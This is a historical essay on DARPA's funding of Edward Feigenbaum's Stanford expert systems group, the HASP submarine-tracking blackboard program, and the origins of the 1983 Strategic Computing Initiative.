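# DARPA funding of Stanford expert systems and the Strategic Computing Initiative

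## How did Stanford's expert systems group come to rely on ARPA money?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is part of the US Defense Department and became DARPA in 1972, when Congress added "Defense" to its name. Its Information Processing Techniques Office, founded in 1962, was the main funder of American research in artificial intelligence through the 1960s and 1970s. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme in chips, parallel computers and AI. Its three intended military applications were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy.

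All three applications needed expert systems, a kind of program developed largely by one group at Stanford University under the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. ARPA had partly funded the group since 1965. Its share of the funding is harder to determine because the group had other funders, one of which probably gave more than ARPA.

### Expert systems, DENDRAL and MYCIN

An expert system applies a specialist's recorded knowledge to problems in one field. Most early systems stored that knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The stored facts and rules make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, finds the rules that apply to the data of a case and draws the conclusions, which may trigger further rules. It can work forward from the data, or backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.

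The first such program was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history of the Initiative, trace it to a chance meeting between Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who was studying how a NASA spacecraft might recognise life on Mars. (DARPA commissioned their book, then withdrew its support, and Alex Roland ended the contract before the work was complete. The two historians never got full access to the agency's records, and found better documents in the garages and attics of former staff.)

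Chemists identify unknown compounds partly with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. They then have to infer the whole molecule from the fragments. Lederberg had an algorithm that could list every possible structure for a given chemical formula, but the lists were very long. Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan, a philosopher by training, interviewed Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi about how they read spectra, and turned their answers into rules for shortening the list. DENDRAL planned which kinds of structure to consider, generated candidates, and tested them against the data. Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's success depended above all on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge, which he called the "knowledge principle."

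MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and Buchanan began in 1972, diagnosed blood infections and recommended treatment. Medical rules seldom hold with certainty, so MYCIN gave its conclusions confidence scores between –1 and 1 (Fikes and Garvey, 2020, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*). The first 475 rules took 20 person-years, according to Roland and Shiman, or about two weeks' work per rule.

MYCIN's builders had kept its rules separate from its inference engine, so they could remove the medical knowledge and keep the rest. The result was EMYCIN, for "Empty MYCIN", the first expert system shell. A shell is an expert system without subject knowledge, to which users can add knowledge from another field. They don't have to build an engine, but they still have to collect the rules, which had been the slow part of building MYCIN.

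### Who paid for the work

Feigenbaum already had ARPA money when he moved to Stanford, as he told the historian of computing Aspray (1989) in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran ARPA's computing office, came to Berkeley in 1964 to set up projects. Feigenbaum was then a barely known assistant professor there, and he supposed that his old teachers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had given Licklider his name. His funding continued without a gap when he moved to Stanford on 1 January 1965. His project was small compared with the AI laboratory that John McCarthy was building at Stanford with ARPA's support, and it could use that laboratory's computer.

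According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DENDRAL began partly on a NASA grant, and Lederberg's first descriptions of his algorithm, from 1964 and 1965, were technical reports to NASA.

A few years later Feigenbaum persuaded Robert Taylor, by then head of the ARPA office, to separate his money from McCarthy's. Feigenbaum remembered that this resulted in two contracts, but the surviving papers suggest a looser separation, at least by the 1970s. In January 1973 McCarthy, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1973) made a single request for three projects, each with its own budget and leaders, in *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Their later progress report on all three projects acknowledges one contract number.

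That proposal is the best evidence of the scale of the funding. McCarthy's laboratory asked for $1.25 million a year, and a small project on network protocols asked for about $50,000. Feigenbaum's group, by then called the Heuristic Programming Project, asked for $200,000, or 13% of the total. This would cover half of Feigenbaum's salary, one full-time researcher, a part-time programmer, three students, some support staff and about $40,000 a year of computer time. The proposal also lists the group's other sponsors, and Feigenbaum has recalled some of the amounts they gave.

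| Sponsor | What the money was for | Sums on record |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA / DARPA | New programs, including Meta-DENDRAL, which inferred rules of mass spectrometry from data | $200,000 a year requested in 1973; later about $400,000, then $800,000 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | DENDRAL itself, 20% of Meta-DENDRAL, Buchanan's salary for five years, and a shared computer | About $1 million a year for DENDRAL and the computer together |
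| NASA | Lederberg's algorithm, then his work on controlling instruments | None stated |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Small projects, on and off | Typical grants of $25,000 to $35,000 |

Feigenbaum said that the NIH had been "a bigger supporter of our work than ARPA". He was speaking from memory, up to 25 years after the events, and his figures were loose, though the lowest of his ARPA sums matches the 1973 budget. The NIH's million also overstates what the group itself received. Much of it paid for SUMEX-AIM, a computer at Stanford's medical school that served AI projects in medicine and biology from 1973 to 1992, and about half of its users were at other institutions. Even so, nothing in the record shows that ARPA's share was larger than the NIH's.

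MYCIN's funding is hard to establish. The program ran on the NIH's computer, but projects there had to find their own funding, so running there does not show who paid for it. A chart that DARPA supplied to Fikes and Garvey includes MYCIN among the systems to which the agency contributed, but it gives no sum or date, so it is weak evidence for calling MYCIN a military-funded program.

The group relied largely on ARPA to start new work, though not for its total income. The 1973 proposal calls ARPA's support the "keystone" of the whole structure. Funding proposals often make such claims, but the plan for Meta-DENDRAL supports this one. ARPA would fund the project for two more years, after which the group hoped that the NSF or the NIH would take over the full cost. ARPA paid for computer science that a medical funder had no obvious reason to fund yet. Its support was also much easier to renew.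 Renewing an NIH grant meant satisfying outside reviewers and took Feigenbaum half a year of work each time, while renewing ARPA support mostly meant keeping the office's staff informed. NSF grants were easy to describe but too small to pay for building anything large.

Little of this work looked military. The 1973 proposal listed five tasks: inferring chemical theory, controlling laboratory instruments, automatic programming, protein structure and climate. It did not include HASP, the group's program for tracking submarines.

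In 1980 the Heuristic Programming Project described itself as a laboratory of about fifty people. In 1984 it became the Knowledge Systems Laboratory, which, according to its own brochure, has over 100 faculty, staff and students in four groups across the departments of computer science and medicine. One of the groups, under Feigenbaum, kept the old name. DARPA was still supporting Feigenbaum's expert systems work when the Initiative took shape, and the NIH was still paying about $1.5 million a year for SUMEX-AIM in 1989.

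### How the agency's terms changed

In the 1960s, a proposal to ARPA briefly stated what the researchers thought was important and roughly how they would work on it. If Feigenbaum decided halfway through a year that machine learning had become more interesting, nobody at the agency minded. Newell, at Carnegie Mellon, remembered the same freedom. Roland and Shiman quote him as saying that once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it".

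Most of the money went to a few places, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the office recruited its managers from the same circle. Roland and Shiman take seriously the complaint that this deprived other universities and ideas of funding, though they note that few computer scientists made it at the time. Feigenbaum granted that outsiders could see an "in" group made up of the students of a handful of professors, and he had been one of those students himself.

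Congress imposed the first real constraint during the Vietnam War, when Senator Mike Mansfield attached an amendment to the defence spending legislation for 1970. Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on basic research by the Defense Department. According to the National Research Council, the Department could still pay for basic research, but only if it was of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. The Council's narrower version fits later events better, since the computing office went on funding basic research for years. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

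Compliance was sometimes superficial. Feigenbaum recalled that his group knew almost nothing about the military but tried to write passages on the military value of its work, and that agency staff found the results silly and took over the job. The staff added their own justifications after the proposals had left Stanford. Students later obtained these under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with military projects he had never heard of. The purposes stated in the agency's files from those years may therefore not reflect what the researchers intended.

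At about the same time, ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, began asking what AI had done for him recently. Feigenbaum helped assemble a long written reply, with DENDRAL as its main example because it solved problems otherwise left to people with doctorates. Lukasik was persuaded, and in about 1972 he told a meeting of contractors that he regarded AI as a long-term investment. People said afterwards that DENDRAL had saved AI. Feigenbaum repeated the claim but admitted that it was a very Stanford-centred view.

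George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, was harder to satisfy. He asked the same six questions about every proposal, including what was new in it, how anyone would measure success, and what the milestones were. He read the contracting documents himself and sent back those without concrete products. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Before he left in 1977, he cut speech research drastically for missing its targets and promoted work with visible military uses, such as a simulated Navy command centre.

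Roland and Shiman estimate that about 60% of the office's budget went to basic research at the start of the 1970s. In fiscal 1980, the share was 42%. Heilmeier was not responsible for all of this decline, since the office had funded only basic research in the 1960s and had begun funding applied work before he took over. The 1980 figure also comes from three years after he left, so it reflects how well the changes lasted.

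These shares cover the whole office, and Feigenbaum's group seems to have fared well. He remembered the Heilmeier years as rough, but any cuts to his own budget as small or nonexistent. In 1974 or 1975, Licklider, then in his second term at the office, had told Feigenbaum to double his request because it was half of what he needed, and Feigenbaum did. It helped that a director like Heilmeier could accept expert systems, since they did a recognisable job and someone could check how well they did it. Feigenbaum regarded MYCIN as the field's defence in this second round, as DENDRAL had been in the first.

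### Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics

By 1980 members of the group were trying to sell their expertise. SUMEX-AIM's own history describes their two companies as offshoots of research done on the NIH's computer.

Teknowledge was Feigenbaum's idea. He invited nineteen other computer scientists, most of them connected with the Heuristic Programming Project, to put in a few thousand dollars each and share the work and the profits. Roland and Shiman give no founding date, but the company was in business by 1980, when it commissioned Frederick Hayes-Roth of the RAND Corporation to teach the Army a two-day seminar on expert systems. His superior at RAND forbade it as a conflict of interest. Hayes-Roth went anyway, found a telegram firing him when he arrived, and became Teknowledge's second full-time employee. The company earned most of its income from consulting, but it also produced two shells,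 a small $12,000 one for personal computers and a more powerful one for larger machines.

IntelliGenetics began in September 1980 as a service for biologists. Three medical school researchers had worked on MOLGEN, a Stanford expert system that planned gene-cloning experiments, and proposed to rent out access to it over a time-shared computer. They gave Feigenbaum a block of stock and a seat on the board, raised venture capital, and installed mainframes in Palo Alto and Paris. Few biologists signed up. By 1983 sales were sluggish, and Feigenbaum suggested turning EMYCIN into a general-purpose shell. The company released the Knowledge Engineering Environment, or KEE, late that year, when it was almost out of money. It then changed its name to IntelliCorp, to sound more like a computer firm, and applied to DARPA for a contract.

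## What did Stanford's submarine-tracking program do, and how well did it work?

HASP was a signal interpretation program, designed to work out which ships, above all submarines, had produced a stream of underwater sounds. The idea came from Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation*, a 1982 account by the program's builders, Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, explains that conventional statistical methods would have needed too much computation to be affordable in a large ocean surveillance system. Roberts thought that AI might do the job with less, since programs such as DENDRAL were already interpreting scientific data.

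At his request, Feigenbaum's group began studying the problem in 1972 and programming in 1973. They worked at Systems Control, a Palo Alto company that knew the military side of the problem and could house secret work. The secrecy may be why the group's 1973 proposal to ARPA left out HASP. Feigenbaum led the project, and H. Penny Nii did the detailed design and much of the programming. Most of the expert knowledge came from John Miller, a recently retired military officer. HASP ended in the autumn of 1975, and the company's scientists continued with a successor, SIAP, from 1976 until early 1980.

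### Telling ships apart by sound

The data came from arrays of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, around the edge of an ocean region. Each array could roughly tell which direction a sound came from, and it produced a separate channel of sound for each wedge of water around it. The program had to use these channels to detect every ship in range, locate it and work out its class.

A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off steady tones and harmonics, which are multiples of the tones' frequencies. On a sonogram, which plots frequency against time, each tone leaves a vertical line. Different classes of ship leave different patterns of lines. If a channel carries the sound of only one ship, identifying it mostly means comparing its pattern with stored examples, and earlier computer aids had some success at this.

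Often, though, a channel contained several ships, and the sound of one ship could spread over several channels. Sound reached the arrays by paths that changed with the time of day and season, and sometimes it stopped arriving. Storms and sea animals added noise, and the submarines that mattered most were also the quietest targets.

Skilled analysts separated the overlapping patterns and identified the ships at the same time, because a good guess about a ship's class helped them decide which lines belonged to it. They also used information from outside the sonogram, such as shipping lanes, intelligence reports and what other arrays had picked up. HASP's builders set out to imitate this way of working.

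### The blackboard

The group spent much of the first year establishing that DENDRAL's method would not work here. DENDRAL could narrow down a list of possible answers, but nobody had a practical way to list every arrangement of ships that might explain a set of sounds. The program would have to build its answer gradually, using each piece of evidence as it arrived.

The builders found a suitable design in Hearsay-II, a speech understanding program at Carnegie Mellon that came out of the ARPA speech research Heilmeier later cut. Its separate modules of knowledge posted and revised partial conclusions on a shared data structure called a blackboard. The name comes from the image of specialists around a real blackboard, each adding to it when the others' notes allow. The design suited speech because sounds suggest words, and a likely word helps to identify an unclear sound.

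HASP's blackboard had five levels. The right-hand column shows entries from an example that Nii and colleagues give, which the next part works through.

| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | A ship's class, location, speed, course and destination | Vessel-1 |
| Source | A part that makes noise, such as a propeller or shaft | Source-1, Source-5 |
| Harmonic set | Lines whose frequencies belong together | Harmonic-1, Harmonic-5 |
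| Line | A steady tone, followed over time | Line-1, Line-25 |
| Segment | A short stretch of a line, with features such as its strength and width | Five minutes of new data |

Modules called knowledge sources made the connections between levels. Each was a set of if-then rules, and most of the rules linked neighbouring levels. One rule dealt with tones that disappear and come back. If a new segment resembled an earlier line whose source had fallen silent less than 30 minutes before, the program added the segment to that line and treated the source as the same, with a confidence of 0.5. Under another rule, if two channels contained matching harmonic sets, the program attributed both sets to one source, with a confidence of 0.6. Some of the most powerful rules skipped levels, since an expert might recognise a class of ship from a single distinctive line.

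The program could reason upward from the data, for example from a harmonic set to the type of machinery that produced it, or downward from an expectation. If a report placed a certain class of ship in the area, and the program had detected one source that fitted, it would search for the other sources such a ship should have. Most of HASP's inferences ran upward. Nii and colleagues thought expectations were especially useful when the signal was weak compared with the noise, but they warned that a program reasoning from them tends to find what it is looking for, so its conclusions need strong checks.

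With so many rules available, the program also needed a way to decide what to do next. It repeated the following cycle:

1. It checked a list of timed reminders. A module might have asked, for instance, to look at a pair of sources again at a set time.
2. It compared new events with its list of unmet expectations, and called the relevant module if an expected event had occurred. An event was either a new piece of data or a recent change to the blackboard.
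3. It chose an event to work on and called the knowledge sources that dealt with events of that kind, giving priority to the most specialised.
4. Those knowledge sources changed the blackboard, which created more events. The cycle ended when none were left.

The program had no formal measure of how accurate its picture was, so it relied on two warning signs. The picture was probably wrong if the program's expectations repeatedly failed, and the program was stuck if it produced only low-confidence conjectures.

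### Identifying Vessel-1

The example shows the program's description of one ship at 4:55 a.m. on the second day of a run. The ship classes are named after flowers, presumably in place of their real names.

The program was already following Source-1, a group of four lines that had faded out at 2:10 and returned at 2:30. When a segment arrived that did not fit any known line, the program created a new line for it, Line-25, then a new harmonic set and a new source, Source-5.

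Connected parts of a ship's machinery turn at fixed relative speeds, so a familiar ratio between two tones suggests that they come from the same ship. A knowledge source called the ratio finder found such a ratio between Source-1 and Source-5. This strengthened the case for assigning both to Vessel-1 and helped to identify them. The best fit was a ship of the Cherry class, with Source-1 as its propeller and Source-5 as its shaft. The program revised its weights for the ship's class to Cherry 8.4, Iris 6.9, Tulip 6.2 and Poppy 4.8.

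Nii and colleagues call these weights an informal measure of confidence, based partly on experts' estimates of how much each rule should count, but don't explain how the program combined them. The weights are not probabilities, since each is greater than 1 and they add up to 26.3. Cherry has the highest weight, but we can't tell from the weights how much likelier it was than Iris.

The program then inferred that if the ship was a Cherry, its shaft should have a "dependency" of 6 and its propeller one of 5 (the builders do not define the term). It had observed the first value but not the second, so it added the second to its list of expectations. Finding that value would raise the weight for Cherry. The program also predicted the ship's next position from its course and speed, and noted a report that a ship of another class, Rose, was due in the area.

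HASP could print its reasons, but its builders had trouble making them useful to analysts. The program worked on all the ships together, while the analysts wanted the full case for one ship at a time, and only the important steps in it. Most expert systems of the time explained their conclusions by retracing their inferences in order, which would not have met either request. The builders had to write another knowledge source to choose the important events and put them in a sensible sequence.

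### From prepared data to real signals

HASP relied on people to look at the sonograms, pick out the line segments and type in descriptions of them. It did not process sound itself, so a large and difficult part of the job depended on human perception. SIAP was an attempt to automate that part.

SIAP's sponsor insisted that it use a signal-processing program that another ARPA contractor had written for a different purpose. This program smoothed away many of the clues that HASP had used and tended to break one broad line into several narrow ones. SIAP could not simply join neighbouring lines, because some of them really were separate. Its builders added a knowledge source that decided whether to join lines from what the blackboard already contained about nearby lines, their sources and the likely classes of ship.

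### MITRE's experiments

Between December 1976 and March 1978, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, ran three experiments at DARPA's Acoustic Research Center. Each compared the program with two expert sonar analysts.

The first experiment tested detection and classification on data derived from real events at sea. MITRE concluded that irrelevant data did not confuse the program and that it did about as well as an expert, but limited this finding to the "restricted ocean scene" of the test. The second experiment tested whether the program could combine data from several arrays, and included a three-hour scene. The program interpreted the scene as well as one of two analysts and better than the other.

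The third experiment tested SIAP's automatic extraction of features from the signal. The program's description of the scene was very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts. Harder scenes did not require much more computing. A later experiment showed that the extra contacts came from the signal-processing program the sponsor had imposed, which turned broad lines into erratic clusters of narrow ones. According to the builders, adding rules for forming lines almost eliminated the problem.

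These are good results for the 1970s, but they come from a paper by the system's builders, Nii and colleagues, who quote MITRE's conclusions without giving scores, error rates or the number of ships. Two analysts are a small sample, and the second experiment showed that they differed in skill. The first two experiments apparently used descriptions prepared by people, since MITRE tested the automatic part only in the third. If so, only the third experiment, which exposed a serious fault, tested the whole process from signal to ship.

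The evidence that the program saved computation is weaker. Its builders estimated that their approach could reduce computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with conventional methods. They reasoned that it made little sense to use huge amounts of computation to extract a faint signal from noise when knowledge of the situation could supply most of the answer. That is plausible, and the cost of computing was the reason for the project. But they did not publish the calculation, and none of the MITRE conclusions they quote compares the program with conventional signal processing.

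SIAP finished in early 1980 with a demonstration on real ocean data in real time. Two years later its builders still wrote about deployment as hypothetical, expecting the program to keep running faster than real time "if the system were deployed". They mentioned successors, then in development, that would let an operator help resolve ambiguities during the analysis. They expected a person and a program together to be far more powerful than either alone, and saw this combination as closer to an aid for analysts than a replacement.

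### Running blackboard programs on parallel computers

Nii and Nelleke Aiello, also at Stanford, later built AGE, a general kit for writing blackboard programs. It became the starting point for a five-year DARPA contract that took effect on 14 March 1985, with Feigenbaum as principal investigator. NASA and Boeing also supported the work.

According to *Expert systems on multiprocessor architectures* (Feigenbaum and Engelmore, 1988), the military needed expert systems with much higher performance than existing hardware and software could provide. Chip technology would soon make it possible to build computers with hundreds or thousands of processors. The project's aim was to find out whether these computers could run expert systems 100 to 1,000 times faster than a single processor.

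Anoop Gupta at Carnegie Mellon had already found that running rules in parallel usually made expert systems only eight to ten times faster. The Stanford researchers hoped to do better by dividing a problem into loosely connected parts. If parallel rules made each part seven times faster, and many parts ran at once, the gains would multiply.

Ordinary blackboard programs ran one knowledge source at a time, chosen by a central scheduler, even though the blackboard model seemed ideal for parallel processing because it pictured specialists all working at once. Any step that has to run alone limits how much parallel processing can speed up a program, which is known as Amdahl's limit. If such steps take up 10% of the original running time, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors are available.

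Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1991), in *Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures*, report experiments with two systems. Cage cautiously extended AGE to machines whose processors share one memory, and kept the central scheduler. Poligon was more radical and designed for machines whose processors each have their own memory. It spread the blackboard over the processors and attached rules directly to the data, so a change to an item triggered the relevant rules without a scheduler.

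The researchers tested both on simulated parallel computers, using Elint, a program that tracked aircraft from their radar emissions. Like HASP, Elint worked upward through levels, in this case from individual observations to radar emitters and then to clusters of emitters, which might be formations of aircraft. Each speed-up below compares a system with its own performance on one processor.

| System and set-up | Processors | Speed-up |
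|---|---|---|
| Cage, knowledge sources in parallel, each round waiting for the slowest | 16 | 2.0 |
| Cage, knowledge sources in parallel, without waiting | 8 | 3.9 |
| Cage, rules in parallel as well | 16 | 5.6 |
| Cage, best result | 32 | 5.9 |
| Poligon, one radar emitter | 64 | 3.6 |
| Poligon, four radar emitters | 128 | 11.5 |

The first Cage test used a different, less even data set than the others, which may account for some of the jump between the first two rows. The scheduler was still the main obstacle. In the first test it took almost half of each cycle, and nothing else could run while it ran. Running the rules in parallel added only about 6% on eight processors, rather than multiplying the speedup as hoped, because the rules accounted for only about a quarter of a knowledge source's running time.

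Poligon avoided the scheduler and did better. It handled four emitters almost as quickly as one, so much of its gain came from following several aircraft at the same time. It could accept a new batch of data every 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 25 for Cage. But a carefully tuned version of Elint written without either blackboard system needed only 0.5 milliseconds. Removing central control also made it hard to get a coherent answer from the program, because many rules were acting independently.

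Poligon's 11.5-fold speedup was far below the hundredfold minimum that the project had set out to investigate. Feigenbaum and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to Elint, which had too few rules to keep many processors busy, and they cautioned against generalising from one application. They had some evidence that a program with more knowledge would make better use of the hardware. When they added dummy rules so that Poligon fired four times as many, it took only 2.2 times as long.

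Elint was also an odd choice for a test of speed. Real radar-listening sites delivered a report only every few seconds, so the researchers had to speed up the data enormously to strain the systems at all. Even Cage, the slower system, could process a batch of eight reports every 0.7 seconds on a single processor, so Elint did not need a parallel computer at the real data rate.

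## Why did DARPA launch the Strategic Computing Initiative, and how much did Japan matter?

The Initiative began as an attempt by Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, to get much more money for computer research. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, turned it into a military programme that he could sell. Fear of Japan probably did more than any other argument to win over Congress, but it was not the main motive for either man.

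### The Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build computers for AI. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. The fifth generation was meant to draw logical inferences instead of mainly doing arithmetic, spread the work over many processors, and eventually understand speech and translate between languages. Cooper thought translation was the main motive, because the language barrier constantly put Japan at a disadvantage in dealing with the West. The government spent a little over 50 billion yen, roughly $300 million to $400 million, less than half the cost of the Initiative.

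The main project ended in 1992, after its researchers had built working parallel inference machines. Hardly anyone used the machines commercially, and the project never produced the promised computers that could converse and translate.

### What Kahn and Cooper wanted

Kahn had helped design the internet's basic protocols and had run the computing office since 1979. He had already won back some of the money the office lost in the 1970s, but he believed the cuts had left universities with more researchers and good ideas than anyone was paying for. He also thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress.

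Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became DARPA's director in 1981 and asked his staff for ideas. That autumn Kahn suggested a research programme that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Japan unveiled its project at almost the same time. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence, and Kahn had complained about funding before Japan's announcement.

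Some of Kahn's allies really were alarmed. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that Japanese companies would bring American advances to market first. When he heard of the project, he recalled, "I got on the horn and started screaming." He wrote to the presidents of computer companies and began working with Cooper and Kahn. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and Cooper's friend and boss, was also worried. His support was valuable because he was helping to plan President Reagan's defence build-up. He had told Cooper that Reagan meant to double the defence budget in five years.

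Cooper did not think Japan was a major threat. He and Kahn visited the Fifth Generation project and came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. But he still used the threat to make his case. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he claimed to have made the trip specifically to collect material for that case.

Cooper described another motive in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993). DARPA's budget for basic research had stayed at about $100 million for years while inflation reduced what it could buy. Cooper asked for large increases two years running, and Congress refused both times. Companies such as IBM and Cray also disliked a government agency influencing computer design. He concluded that he needed a big, visible programme aimed at military problems, from which he could divert some money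 to basic research. He thought he might take $30 million or $40 million from a programme of $100 million. He remembered telling researchers that "no one will see it". The researchers disliked working to specific objectives but accepted the arrangement.

Cooper told this story ten years after the events and clearly enjoyed telling it. But if it is accurate, his views were closer to Kahn's than their arguments at the time suggested.

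### Three drafts

Kahn and his colleagues produced three main versions of the plan in 13 months. The research areas stayed much the same, but the justification changed each time.

| Draft | Main justification | Planned cost | Military applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japanese competition | $648–730 million over six years | A list of possibilities, of which one or two might mature in that time |
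| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | $689 million for the first phase of a ten-year programme | Pilot's assistant, battle management and underwater vehicle, mostly in the second phase |
| 28 October 1983 | Specific military problems | About $600 million for the first five years | Pilot's associate, naval battle management and land vehicle, from the start |

In the first draft, Kahn argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and now planned to spend five times as much on general AI technology. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the reason for the programme, but Kahn still described it as "a fifth generation activity".

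The executive summary of the final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983; Roland and Shiman's history has the same title), does not mention Japan. It begins with the need for computers that can help American forces "hold the field against larger forces" and adapt when an enemy does something unexpected. If Japan had been the main reason for the programme, it would be odd for DARPA to drop Japan from the opening argument while keeping the same research on chips, computers and AI.

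The changes had more to do with Cooper's disagreement with Kahn. Kahn wanted to develop the technology first and let the uses follow. He compared research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described in advance what they would find. Cooper wanted specific military uses, with dates and measurable milestones. He expected these to "pull" the technology forward, as the goal of a moon landing had in the Apollo programme. He believed Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it was for.

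Kahn added applications to the May draft, but Cooper still found it too hard to sell. In September, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had it rewritten by Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just arrived from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Kahn thought the result "inflammatory" and agreed to supply the missing timetables only if nobody's name appeared on the document.

The new plan reversed the argument. The applications would determine what AI had to do, the AI would determine what computers it needed, and the computers would determine the chips. Roland and Shiman see a serious difficulty with this, because the people building the applications had to start designing them before the technology existed. If they could rely on it to arrive on schedule, the research was probably not very ambitious. Otherwise they would have to use existing technology, and the applications would not drive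 the development of new technology.

DARPA's planned division of spending changed much less than its argument for the programme. In May, Kahn had allotted 19% of first-phase spending to applications. In DARPA's final plan the share was 12% in 1984, 16% in 1985 and 18% in 1986, although the planners expected it to rise quickly in the late 1980s. These figures fit Cooper's later account of a military programme that would also pay for research, but they don't prove it, because the plan's "technology base" included a lot of engineering as well as basic research.

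### Feigenbaum's warning and the sale to Congress

Feigenbaum became the best-known advocate of an American response to Japan. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, after visiting Japan. They argued that the Japanese were about to dominate AI, another technology invented in the United States, and that Americans had not noticed the danger.

He repeated the warning to the House science committee, saying that reasoning machines were inevitable and the "manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond, and compared it to the Japanese ministry behind the project. He also had a good deal to gain, since DARPA had supported his research for 18 years and he had stakes in Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics, which both later won contracts under the Initiative.

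Many computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little". Cooper and Kahn had also seen the Japanese work and did not share his view. The outcome of the Fifth Generation project supports the sceptics, at least on whether it would give Japan the lead in AI. The book influenced Congress, but it came out after Kahn's first draft, so it cannot have inspired the Initiative.

In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA and the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He pointed to what Japan had done to American carmakers and was doing to chipmakers, and predicted the same for computer makers. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista told him to spend substantially more. Congress approved the Initiative in the defence appropriations for 1984, which Reagan signed on 8 December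 1983.

Roland and Shiman judge that Japan did more to sell the programme in Congress than the programme's military uses or research value did. That seems right, because Congress had twice refused Cooper's requests for basic research, and its staff were now urging him to ask for more. But the new request also included specific military applications and came during a defence build-up. Congress might have approved some version of it even without Japan's Fifth Generation project, perhaps with less money.

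### The three applications

DARPA chose one application for each military service, partly because it wanted all three services to adopt the technology. Each application was also meant to advance a different branch of AI.

The Army's autonomous land vehicle was the main test of computer vision because it had to drive itself. The plan's example was a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h. An expert system would plan the route from a digital map, check the vehicle's position against landmarks and find a way round unexpected obstacles. On arrival, the vehicle would identify targets and report back.

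The Air Force's pilot's associate would help a pilot who had too much information and too many controls to deal with in combat. It would watch for early signs of mechanical trouble, keep track of the mission and advise on tactics. It could adjust the controls to suit that pilot if a wing was damaged. It had to understand speech in a cockpit with noise up to 115 decibels, so it was the main test of speech recognition.

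The Navy's battle management system was for the commander of a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. It would combine uncertain reports into a picture of the enemy's forces, much as HASP had done with sounds. It would also suggest what the enemy intended, propose and rank responses, simulate their likely results and explain the rankings. Once the commander had chosen a response, the system would write the operation plan and monitor how well the plan was working. Commanders would question the system in ordinary English, which made it the main test of natural language. It built on an existing DARPA project aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*.

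### Targets for expert systems

DARPA's planners estimated how large and fast the expert systems needed to be. A rule "fires" when the program checks it, finds that it applies and acts on it. In 1983 a single firing could take tens of thousands of computer instructions.

| System | Number of rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 firings a second |
| Land vehicle, navigation only | About 6,500 | 7,000 firings a second |
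| Pilot's associate | Several thousand just to monitor basic flight systems | Perhaps 100 times existing rates |
| Naval battle management | About 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |
| Final goal | 30,000 | 12,000 firings a second, at up to five times real time |

A program that runs in real time keeps pace with events. At five times real time, it could work through 100 seconds of a simulated battle in 20 seconds, leaving the commander time to compare several options. (Roland and Shiman give the multiple as five in one place and six in another. The plan has five.)

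The planners got the vehicle's figures by scaling up from laboratory experiments. They warned that rules per second were useful only for rough comparison, because later rules would be more complicated than those of 1983.

Even so, the speed targets were very ambitious. The vehicle needed rules to fire 70 to 140 times faster than they did in existing systems, on a computer that used less than a kilowatt and took up no more than 15 cubic feet. The planners expected the circuits in ordinary single-processor computers to get at most 20% to 30% faster each year, or about six to fourteen times faster over ten years. They were relying on parallel computers for much of the rest. Feigenbaum's group later tested that approach with Cage and Poligon.

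Collecting the rules was another problem. MYCIN's builders had needed about two weeks per rule, and at that pace 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Later teams could expect to work faster, since MYCIN's builders were developing their methods as they went. But the planners agreed that collecting rules was still the slowest part of the job, and they wanted tools that would take in knowledge directly from experts, documents and data.

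DARPA wanted general software that all three applications, and later ones, could share, rather than three unrelated expert systems. EMYCIN had applied the same idea on a much smaller scale. The common shell also had to handle uncertain knowledge and missing or faulty data, and to let several expert systems work together.

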